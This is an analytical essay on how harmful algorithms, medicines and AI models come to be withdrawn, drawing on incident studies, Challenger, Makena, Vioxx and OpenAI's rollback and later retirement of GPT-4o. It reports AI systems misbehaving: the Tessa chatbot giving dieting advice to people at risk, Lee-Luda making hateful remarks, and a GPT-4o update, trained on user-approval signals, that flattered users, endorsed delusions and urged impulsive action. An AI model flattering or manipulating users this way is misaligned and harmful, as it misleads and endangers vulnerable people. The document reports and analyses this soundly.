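An algorithm has no staff of its own to lobby for it, so it might be easier to end than an agency. The main evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues, who searched three AI incident databases, research articles and news reports for algorithms that critics wanted to stop, and asked campaigners and academics for more. They then chose 40 cases from different fields with enough public documents to establish a timeline. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States.

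They derived six phases from these timelines and called them discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip one or more.

Pittsburgh's trial of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen, went through most of these stages. The city began the trial with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017, but the public discovered it only in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper. Students at the university then requested official records to find out how the trial worked (diagnosis). In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, they held online meetings and started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures (dissemination). The city replied that the trial had already ended (dialogue), and in September the council voted to ban predictive policing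 permanently (decision). Death is the stage when the owner shuts the system down and deals with what it leaves behind.

Outsiders can find it hard to diagnose an algorithm's problems when they cannot run it themselves. Missouri published its plan for an algorithm that would decide who qualified for home care. Legal aid groups and researchers asked nurses to fill in the assessments, then used the answers to estimate what would happen to 1,200 patients. They found that many people would lose care.

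Operators often respond to a complaint by denying it at first. The US National Eating Disorders Association had offered a chatbot called Tessa since February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice on counting calories and losing weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A vice-president of the association accused the activist of lying. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

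Other owners repair a system instead of ending it. Jordan's government used an algorithm to decide who received cash assistance and how much. After complaints, it stopped using the algorithm to set amounts but kept using it to choose recipients. The programme was still running when Johnson and colleagues published their study.

They also identified seven factors that seemed to affect whether an algorithm ended and how long that took.

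| Factor | Faster ending | Slower ending |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumers use the product themselves | An organisation applies it to people who may not know |
| Purpose | Critics can see and challenge the stated aim | The owner does not make its aim clear |
| Dependencies | The product stands alone | Other processes rely on its results |
| Public notice | The owner publishes its plans before launch | The public learns of the system months or years later |
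| Access for testing | Outsiders can try the system | Only the owner can run it |
| Visibility of criticism | The press or a popular post spreads the complaint | Critics and owner deal with it privately |
| Law and oversight | A new rule bans the use outright | Critics must rely on older laws in court |

Companies withdrew stand-alone consumer products fastest. Meta took down a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, and a South Korean start-up withdrew the chatbot Lee-Luda 20 days after launch because it made hateful remarks. Systems that government officials used to make decisions about other people usually lasted much longer. Arkansas used its home care algorithm for about three years before a court stopped it, although one patient had asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessment.

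The cases do not show which of the seven factors matters most, because the factors tend to occur together. A chatbot, for example, is a standalone system, its users know about it, anyone can test it, and a screenshot is enough to spread a complaint. If it were shut down quickly, the dependency explanation and the blame explanation would fit equally well.

In 2020, British exam boards used an algorithm to grade A-levels, which affect university places, and abandoned the results within about a week of worldwide protests. This official system was withdrawn as quickly as a chatbot even though universities relied on it, which suggests that visible anger can overcome dependencies. But the case doesn't clearly separate the effects of anger and dependencies, because teachers had already assessed the students, giving the boards a fallback that Arkansas lacked.

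Long delays in court cases can also mislead, because a system may have been switched off before the ruling. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition after a Reuters investigation in 2020, three years before the Federal Trade Commission's ban. Publicity had probably ended the use already, but anyone who looked only at the date of the ban would credit the regulator.

### How far the 24 endings can be generalised

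Of the 40 algorithms, 24 (60%) had ended in at least one place. Lewis found almost the same share for agencies, but the match is a coincidence, and neither figure measures how likely a risky AI system is to be withdrawn.

The study included only algorithms that somebody had called to end. It leaves out systems whose harm nobody noticed, which probably keep running, so 60% may be too high for harmful algorithms in general. It also leaves out systems that their owners dropped without public argument, so the figure may be too low for algorithms of all kinds. Because Johnson and colleagues needed public documents, their sample also favoured cases with press coverage, which they found speeds up endings.

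A system counts as abandoned if it was dropped "in at least one place", even if it is still used elsewhere. The predictive policing software PredPol counts because the Los Angeles police stopped using it after nine years and Palo Alto dropped its contract. Records later showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of other US cities, so a count by city would have recorded mostly continued use.

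### Cost, performance and changed priorities

Chappidi and Singh used two sources to find quieter endings. The first was a public database of AI incidents and controversies with 2,109 entries. They searched its records of owners' responses for words such as "suspension" and "closure", then removed cases that did not involve AI and cases where the owner had updated the system or brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had already been in service.

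Fewer than 5% of the entries recorded an abandoned system, even though each concerned a publicised problem. This is only weak evidence against the sceptics, because many of the problems were probably too small to justify abandoning a system, and a database that relies on volunteers may miss systems that were abandoned later.

Their second source was a survey of 28 people who build or manage AI systems. Respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, for very different reasons from those in the database. Each project could have several reasons. The table gives a range where the article's text and its own summary table differ slightly.

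| Reason | Database cases (91) | Abandoned projects in the survey (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from staff, users or the public | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical problems, including poor performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Priorities and other organisational matters | 3–10 | 8 |
| Cost, skills or time | 4 | 6 |

Nine of the 12 projects ended without any ethical complaint. One organisation gave up building its own language model because it lacked the computing power and data, and found it easier to buy one. Another team decided only at the evaluation stage that its method was not scientifically sound. Such decisions seldom make the news, so a list of public controversies would miss them.

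The two sources differ partly because journalists write about bias and privacy but rarely see a company's budget. Employees may also prefer to tell a researcher that a project was too expensive rather than unethical. Stanford University's language model Alpaca shows how the reasons can mix. Critics worried that it would spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

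The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered. Most of the projects ended during planning, data collection or testing, and only one respondent said their project stopped at deployment. At the earlier stages a project has no users and few dependencies. So the survey supports the view that organisations often drop AI projects, but it provides little evidence about withdrawing a system that people already use every day.

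Respondents also described five projects that went ahead although they thought their organisations should have stopped them. In one, a worker warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases gave false answers, but the client wanted a solution that used AI. The worker's account suggests that the client wanted AI before anyone had measured the system's benefits. The client may still have believed that the benefits were large, as the sceptics believe they usually are when a system survives.

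Decisions to end a system because of its cost or performance depend mainly on B, the yearly benefit of keeping it. When B falls below zero, a manager can drop the system without considering its dangers. This protects the public from risky systems that are also useless, but not from one that works well every day and has a small chance of causing a disaster.

### Scheduled retirement of models

Developers of hosted models routinely retire old versions, announcing a shutdown date for each and recommending a successor. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its older GPT-3 models the following January and told customers which newer models to use instead. Developers don't have to prove that an old model is dangerous before retiring it. It takes up computers and staff time, and its successor usually does the work better or more cheaply.

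Model retirements are some of the sceptics' best evidence, because they involve AI systems in daily use with many dependencies that the developer cannot see. The developer sets a retirement date and leaves each customer to find out what relies on the model before then. Most of the burden of removal falls on customers, which makes the decision easier for the developer, though users can still object, as some did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

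However, nearly all of these retirements are replacements. Little is lost, because a better model is already available, and customers have months to prepare. If a warning concerned a developer's newest model, there would be no better successor and perhaps only days to act. Frequent retirement gives an organisation practice in changing models but also leaves fewer old ones to fall back on.

### Replacements and warnings

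Several of the best-known cases among Johnson and colleagues' 24 endings were at least partly replacements, though the researchers do not separate these from removals. The New York police banned the use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition product, but the same policy set rules for continuing to use facial recognition. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and began to advertise "Data-Driven Community Policing". Another police technology company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software. Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration but described the model as available to researchers.

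Britain's exam boards returned to teachers' judgements instead of buying another algorithm. Pittsburgh and Somerville, Massachusetts, each banned a whole type of use. Somerville's ban covered facial recognition by city employees. Chappidi and Singh also found that some decisions to stop were reversed. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it, and several survey respondents expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

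The cases also differ in what prompted the decision. In Arkansas and Idaho, people had already lost care or had their budgets cut. British students had received their grades, and Lee-Luda's users had read its insults. In New Zealand, a minister halted a model for predicting child abuse before anyone used it, after research for its ethics approval raised serious concerns. Amazon gave up its hiring tool after finding that it favoured men, and Somerville passed its ban before it had a system to switch off.

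Most of these early decisions stopped a system that was not yet in regular service. Oregon's child welfare tool is a more useful example because staff were already using it. The department ended it without an identified case of harm to a child or family in Oregon, after a news story reported that tools of this kind, including a similar one in Pennsylvania, could worsen racial disparities. But the tool was a pilot, which is easier to stop than a permanent service, and a US senator had contacted the department about racial bias immediately after the story appeared.

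## Whether withdrawal waits for visible harm

Oregon retired its child welfare tool although nobody had identified a case of harm there, whereas General Motors began to recall its faulty ignition switches only after people had died. The explanations differ on which case is more typical. If blame keeps systems running, most withdrawals should follow harm that outsiders can trace, because keeping the system then becomes dangerous for the official in charge. The psychological view implies much the same if people take years without an accident as proof of safety. If hidden dependencies are the obstacle, they are as hard to remove after an accident as before it, so harm should matter only because it raises the estimate of p, the yearly chance of serious harm. Sceptics expect organisations to withdraw many systems that have harmed nobody.

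### What a quiet record proves

Suppose a system has run for 36 months without an incident. If the chance of an incident is r each month, and one month's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of 36 clean months is (1 − r)^36. For a monthly risk of 8%, this is about 5%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff for ruling out a risk, so by that standard three clean years rule out only monthly risks of about 8% or more.

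The rule of three is a shortcut for this sum. After n independent periods without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 36 months without an incident, the rule gives an upper bound of about 8% a month. A monthly risk of 8% means a 63% chance of at least one incident over a year. We therefore can't rule out, from three clean years alone, that the system will probably cause an incident in the next twelve months. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 clean years.

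An organisation can accumulate enough clean years sooner by combining records. A hundred hospitals that each ran the same system for three years without incident have 300 clean years between them. But the rule applies only to independent periods. If one faulty update could affect every hospital on the same day, the combined record provides only three years of evidence about that risk.

Drug researchers use the rule of three when a feared side effect has not appeared in any trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature. The rule also works for subgroups, but the upper bound is higher because there are fewer patients. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 1,000, but if only 60 of them were over 80, the bound for that age group is 1 in 20. An AI system can similarly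 have a reassuring record overall but hardly any record for a small group of the people it affects.

The bound is an upper limit on the incident rate, and the true rate is usually well below it. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed any incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If an organisation hears about only one incident in four, the true rate could still be as high as about 32% a month after 36 months without a report. The British police had this problem with their database searches, because nobody counted the people officers questioned after a false match.

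A manager may care less about the upper bound than about how far a clean record should change their mind. Suppose they give even odds to two possibilities: the system is safe, or it has a 1% chance each year of causing serious harm. A safe system is certain to get through three clean years, and a dangerous one has a 97% chance of doing so. After three clean years, the chance that the system is dangerous is therefore

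0.97 ÷ (1 + 0.97) = 49%

The manager has learned almost nothing. It would take about 220 clean years to bring the figure down to 10%. A clean record is much better evidence against a danger that would show up often (see table).

| Yearly risk if the system is dangerous | Chance that it is dangerous after 3 clean years | After 10 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

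Both calculations assume that the system, its users and its surroundings stay the same. If a company lets its chatbot issue refunds after three years of only answering questions, the three clean years include no refunds. Similarly, five clean months since a major update are compatible with a monthly risk of up to 45%, however long the earlier versions ran without trouble. AI systems change more often than most machines, so the clean record that applies to the current version and its current use tends to be shorter than the system's total time in service.

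### How people judge near misses

Many records with no visible harm contain near misses, in which only luck prevented harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and significantly differently from the one whose mission had failed.

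In a second set of experiments, people chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data about failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

This could be sensible, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than feared. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation but concluded that it did not account for the results. The near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If managers react the same way, giving them an accurate figure for p may not stop them from taking comfort in a lucky record.

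The lucky manager's ratings show outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. In the best-known demonstration, a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, people judged medical decisions partly by what later happened to the patient. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, published their plan in advance, repeated the experiment and found the bias again. Experience does not seem to remove it. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, describes a study in which pilots judged decisions in simulated flights by their results.

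But near misses do not always reassure people. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, examines how they can lead people to take more risks or fewer. According to the researchers' explanation on PreventionWeb, people can take the same escape as proof of resilience or of vulnerability. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes or that it was nearly destroyed.

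In January 2026, a Waymo car drove past a school bus while pupils were boarding. Without disputing any of the facts, Waymo could count this as another encounter in which nobody was hurt, and the school district could count it as one in which a child might have stepped into the road.

Near misses can serve as warnings only if somebody reports them. Patient Safety Learning (2021) summarises a study by Jung and colleagues of whether radiotherapy staff felt safe to speak up without being punished. Feeling safe affected reporting most strongly for the near misses that had come closest to harming a patient. Where people fear blame, the most informative near misses are therefore the most likely to go unreported. The engineers who hid design faults from their weekly progress meeting had the same problem.

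### Challenger

NASA had launched the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the shuttle's rocket boosters. Engineers had found an eroded O-ring after the second shuttle flight and more on later flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion.

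In a chapter of a history published by NASA, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why the flights continued. After the first erosion, engineers inspected the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision became the precedent for the next one. The warnings were also hard to interpret, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a damaged one, and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later the damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the boosters were working as expected. Vaughan calls this gradual change the normalisation of deviance.

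The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticized how officials reasoned about seal erosion in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials were reassured because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, which they called a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a crack appears a third of the way through a bridge beam, the design has already failed. He also compared relying on earlier successful flights to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

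He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successful flights could not settle this disagreement. They put an upper bound of about 12% on the loss rate, far above even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Someone who initially considered loss rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right after the 24th flight. The loss of the 25th would then have raised that chance to 99.9%.

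An accident can be much stronger evidence than a long run of successes, so it is partly rational for organisations to reconsider their systems after one. But NASA did not have to wait for a crash before acting on the danger to Challenger. Feynman pointed out that if the risk was not tiny, flights would show troubles and near failures before a disaster, and the eroded seals on earlier shuttle flights were such a warning. Challenger also launched in much colder weather than any previous flight, so the earlier record did not cover those conditions.

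The official account puts more emphasis on information that did not reach the people who made the final decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they did not know the recent history of the O-rings. They also did not know that Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), or that its engineers still objected after their managers had changed position. The commission thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known everything. But it also found that NASA had played down the joint problem in briefings to management as the problem grew worse, which is closer to the blame explanation.

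Vaughan denies that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, and attributes the Challenger accident to mistake, not misconduct. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of her account persuasive but thinks it goes too far. That managers followed the rules does not prove they acted in good faith, since people can also use rules as cover. Vaughan also had limited access to what happened inside Thiokol. Its engineers took the very unusual step of recommending against launch without firm data, and its managers then left them out of the decision. Meiksins suggests that the engineers may have been more worried before the accident than the documents show.

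If Vaughan is right, honest and competent people can come to accept a danger without any pressure to hide it, although she thinks tight budgets and schedules made this easier. If the commission is right, better reporting might have been enough to save the crew. Both accounts fit how NASA handled other faults. It halted flights, without waiting for a death, when a problem plainly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating.

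After the accident NASA stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. It then resumed flights and continued to treat familiar damage as normal. Pieces of insulating foam had been hitting the shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA classed the resulting damage as a maintenance problem. In February 2003 foam damage destroyed *Columbia* and killed another seven people.

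A few months earlier, a researcher who had written his thesis on the shuttle had submitted a newspaper article arguing that NASA was nearly certain to lose another one (The Honest Broker, *Lost in Space*, 2024). He relied only on the programme's history and simple probability. At a risk of 1 in 50 per flight, for example, the chance of at least one loss in 100 flights is 87%. NASA had fixed the joint that caused the first disaster, but the overall risk remained high.

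### Delays in withdrawing medicines

Medicines give better evidence of how often organisations wait for harm than famous accidents, which cannot show frequency. Journals and regulators record when a warning about a medicine appeared and when somebody acted on it. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, textbooks and medical databases for prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn over safety concerns between 1950 and 2014. For each one, they looked up the first published report of the harmful reaction.

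The median delay between that report and the first withdrawal anywhere in the world was six years, and a quarter of the medicines had delays of 15 years or more. For medicines launched after 1960, the median was three years. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the last withdrawal in the study was in 2013, so a medicine launched in 2000 could not have a 20-year delay. Onakpoya and colleagues found that first reports came sooner after launch over the decades, but that withdrawals did not consistently follow those reports any faster.

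A delay of several years does not prove that anyone stalled. The first report of a reaction may describe a single patient who would have fallen ill anyway, and withdrawing every medicine after one such report would remove many good ones. But the delays suggest that withdrawals can be slow even without hidden dependencies, since a doctor can usually prescribe something else and no other medicine stops working when one leaves the market.

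Onakpoya and colleagues also recorded the strongest evidence available before each withdrawal.

| Strongest evidence before withdrawal | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews of several studies | 6 | 1% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 6% |
| Studies that followed groups of patients without randomising them | 43 | 9% |
| Reports of individual cases, and similar evidence | 330 | 71% |
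| Reasoning about how the medicine works | 56 | 12% |

Most withdrawals thus followed reports about particular patients, which are the medical version of visible harm. Deaths played a part in a quarter of them. However, 49 withdrawals, about one in ten, rested on animal studies, for example when a substance caused cancer in rats. These withdrawals did not require evidence that a person had been injured.

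Among medicines later withdrawn, case reports were the main evidence against 85% of those launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s, and 35% of those launched since 2000, though the last group contained only 26 medicines. Perhaps organisations rely less on reports of individual harm once somebody routinely collects better evidence.

Visible harm in one country often did not lead to withdrawal elsewhere. Only 43 of the medicines (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawals were rarer in Africa than on any other continent, and many African countries have weak systems for monitoring medicines. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency between countries, because Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each medicine had been on sale, and a country cannot withdraw a medicine it never approved.

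A larger limitation is that the study includes only medicines that were eventually withdrawn. It leaves out those that stayed on the market after similar warnings, some of which were surely safe, though others may not have been. Onakpoya and colleagues note that fewer than 2% of the new medicines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. The data therefore show how long withdrawals took, but not how likely a warning is to lead to one.

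### Makena and Vioxx

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, is a case where the evidence against a product concerned its benefit and there was no public scandal over injuries. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The agency used an accelerated procedure, which lets a medicine for a serious condition be sold before anyone has shown that it improves patients' health. A first trial had found fewer early births among women who took Makena but had not shown that their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

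The second trial of Makena enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries, according to RAPS (2020), the news service of a professional society for regulatory staff. It found no benefit for the babies and no reduction in early births. BioPharma Dive dates this result to 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the maker asked for a hearing, and the FDA held it two years later. The agency withdrew its approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial result and two and a half years after the drug centre's proposal.

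Witten (2023) sets out the arguments in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*. Both sides agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, and the expert committee voted 15 to 0 the same way. The company, Covis, argued that the second trial could not overturn the good result of the first because it had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. Covis proposed keeping Makena on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another trial. The drug centre replied that it had found no group of women who benefited in the second trial, and little evidence from either trial that women at higher risk responded better. The committee voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena worked.

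Some of the company's arguments resemble those for keeping an AI system running while its owner investigates. Covis warned that women would turn to less regulated pharmacies that mixed their own versions, and that Black women, who have more premature births, would lose their only option. It also said a new trial would be easier if the medicine stayed on the market. The patient representative's reaction suggested the opposite. She said that if she were asked to join a randomised trial while Makena was on the market, she would find a way to get the drug. Another committee member said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during a further trial.

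Makena's risks were modest or uncertain. It could cause blood clots and allergic reactions, and one study had linked its active ingredient to cancer in the children of women who took it, although the FDA's staff acknowledged the study's limitations. In the withdrawal comparison, p × H was small, but the benefit, B, seemed to be about zero, so even a small risk was a reason to withdraw the drug. When the FDA announced its decision, it explained that an approved drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, and that Makena's no longer did.

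Organised interests and legal procedure explain the delay better than psychology does, because the FDA's own staff wanted to withdraw Makena. Covis had a right to a hearing under rules that Congress has since changed, and it kept selling the medicine while it waited. Fortune (2023) reports that the company repeatedly tried to keep Makena available during further studies. According to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*, annual sales fell from $387 million in 2017 to $122 million in 2019. Generic competition probably explains some of the fall, but doctors may also have been abandoning the medicine long before the FDA withdrew its approval.

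The painkiller Vioxx left the market much faster once its maker, Merck, had a clear trial result. Merck launched it in 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and by 2003 was selling about $2.5 billion of it a year. A trial in about 2,600 people was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. In September 2004 the trial's safety board reported that people taking the drug had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as people taking a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide within about a week, without an order from any regulator.

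People had been harmed, but doctors could not have seen this in their own patients. The trial found 1.5 such events per 100 patients each year with Vioxx and 0.8 without it. A doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra event every seven years, and heart attacks are so common in older people that nobody could have told which one the drug had caused. Only a comparison with similar people who did not take Vioxx could show the increase.

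The speed of the final decision is also slightly misleading, because a trial in 2000 had already found several times as many heart attacks among people taking Vioxx as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group. The label gained a warning in 2002, and sales continued. Vioxx and Makena each stayed on the market for about four years after the first trial that raised serious doubts.

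Merck gave up Vioxx voluntarily, while Covis fought to keep Makena, whose sales were shrinking. Vioxx was worth far more, so profit alone does not explain the companies' decisions. One difference is that Merck had proof of injury and would have faced enormous liability for every heart attack after September 2004. It still paid $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over earlier ones. Covis faced little such liability, because it is hard to sue over a premature birth that a medicine failed to prevent. Patients could also replace Vioxx with other painkillers, but had no approved alternative to Makena.

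Merck's decision was unusual only in its scale. RAPS reports that when drugs with accelerated approval fail their later trials, the FDA has largely relied on companies to withdraw them. This works reasonably well with willing companies, but withdrawal can take a long time when a company is unwilling, as happened with Makena.

### How much difference visible harm makes

Companies and regulators have withdrawn medicines without visible harm, because of animal studies, a trial that found no benefit, or heart attacks that only statistics could link to the drug. Even visible harm does not always lead to withdrawal. Many medicines stayed on sale in some countries after patients in others had died, the Post Office kept Horizon in its branches long after the system's errors had ruined people, and the space shuttle kept flying until 25 years after the *Challenger* disaster.

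Visible harm seems to shorten the argument over withdrawal. Without it, someone has to produce equally persuasive evidence, which in medicine usually means an expensive trial. This fits the blame explanation best, because evidence of harm in a published trial exposes a company to liability much as a known victim does. The psychological account helps explain why NASA's staff were reassured by flights that should have worried them, but it adds little on Makena. The sceptics are right that withdrawals without visible harm happen regularly, but their case is weaker if they mean that these happen promptly.

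Someone also looked for problems in the abandoned algorithms before the public could find any. Amazon dropped its hiring tool after its own checks, and New Zealand's minister stopped a model for predicting child abuse during an ethics review.

### Differences between medicines and AI systems

Medicines are a favourable case partly because they come in measured doses. If people who take more of a medicine suffer more harm, that is good evidence that the medicine is the cause, and a worried doctor can halve the dose. AI systems have no comparable unit. A thousand conversations with a chatbot may be less dangerous than one request to change a hospital's prescribing software, and the same model can be safe in one job but dangerous in another.

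Developers can run controlled trials for some harms. To find out whether a new version of a chatbot gives more bad medical advice than the old one, a developer can randomly assign users to the two versions and compare the answers. With millions of users this could take days, whereas Makena's second trial took years. But the method depends on the harm falling on the people who use the product. If a model helps one user attack a power grid, everyone loses electricity, including users in the comparison group. A trial is also useless for a disaster so severe that it must not happen even once. Evidence about such dangers has to come from tests in artificial settings, which are closer to animal studies, and people can always argue that the system would behave differently in the real world.

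A medicine also remains the same substance for decades, so evidence gathered in 2000 still applies in 2004. But developers may replace a hosted model several times in four years, and each time they can say, sometimes correctly, that an earlier warning concerned a version no longer in use. Waymo gave the Austin school district a similar answer, saying that an update had already improved its cars.

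The FDA also had files on Makena and an approval it could withdraw. It had ordered the second trial as a condition of that approval, so the company could not quietly ignore a bad result. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to drug regulators, though doctors often don't. Most AI systems have no approval that an authority could revoke, and the developer or deployer usually holds the first evidence of danger. In the British police case, the data protection regulator learned of the bias long after the Home Office did. Until then, the organisations that knew about the bias were also the ones that wanted to keep using the system.

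## What happened when AI models were withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

A developer can switch off a hosted model for every customer within a day, so models rarely stay in service because of technical difficulty. Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 help show what else keeps them there. OpenAI reversed an update to its model GPT-4o within days, then removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, brought it back and later retired it. The US government forced Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to switch off two new products. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its classified systems.

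### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and then changed it several times under the same name. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

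The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

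Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it did well in the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company had no figures for how often the update might encourage someone to do something dangerous. It had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions alone. It went ahead with the launch, and later called that the wrong decision.

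A small trial would probably have missed a rare harm even if OpenAI had looked for it. Suppose 10,000 people had tried the update and none had been seriously harmed. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 in 10,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so that rate would mean 150,000 people seriously harmed.

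OpenAI monitored use of the update over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for all users. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

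This withdrawal was about as easy as a withdrawal can be. OpenAI had a working earlier version that everybody had been using the week before, and almost nobody had had time to build anything around the new one. OpenAI had not announced the update, expecting people to find the change subtle. It first tried to repair the new version by changing the system prompt, but started the withdrawal the next day without waiting to see whether that was enough.

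The earlier version was also sycophantic, though less so, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The withdrawal therefore removed only the worst of the flattery. Many users were very fond of the version that remained.

### What GPT-4o's users lost

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it moved everyone on ChatGPT to the new model and removed the option to choose GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that filled Reddit almost at once. Some people had lost workflows they had built around an older model, or suspected ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper and less capable models. Others felt they had lost a companion. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one person wrote that GPT-4o's warmth had "felt... human" and that the model had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of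 the darkest periods of their life.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return, and the company restored it for paying users. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly removing models they depended on had been a mistake.

Users have also become attached to models other than GPT-4o, including some whose retirement was announced in advance. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a funeral for Claude 3. Anthropic had announced in May that it would retire three models from that family, and it had cut off access two months later. One speaker wondered whether everything about themselves was "downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet". Some of the grief was probably theatrical, since the evening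 ended with an attempt to raise the model from the dead. Anthropic did not bring the models back.

In the withdrawal comparison, a user's attachment counts toward B, the benefit of keeping the system, but it is hard to say how much. Someone who talks to GPT-4o every evening may lose real comfort when it goes. They may also dislike the change mainly because it is a change, as the work on status quo bias would predict, and get used to the new model within weeks. Angry posts written in the first three days are not enough to tell which is happening.

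When OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. For most people, the loss must have been small or temporary. OpenAI also pointed to its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It had changed their personality in response to the complaints and added settings that let people choose a warmer or more enthusiastic style.

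The 0.1% figure probably understates how attached users were to GPT-4o. Only paying users could choose it, so if one ChatGPT user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. And with 700 million people using ChatGPT every week by August 2025, even 0.1% is likely to be several hundred thousand people.

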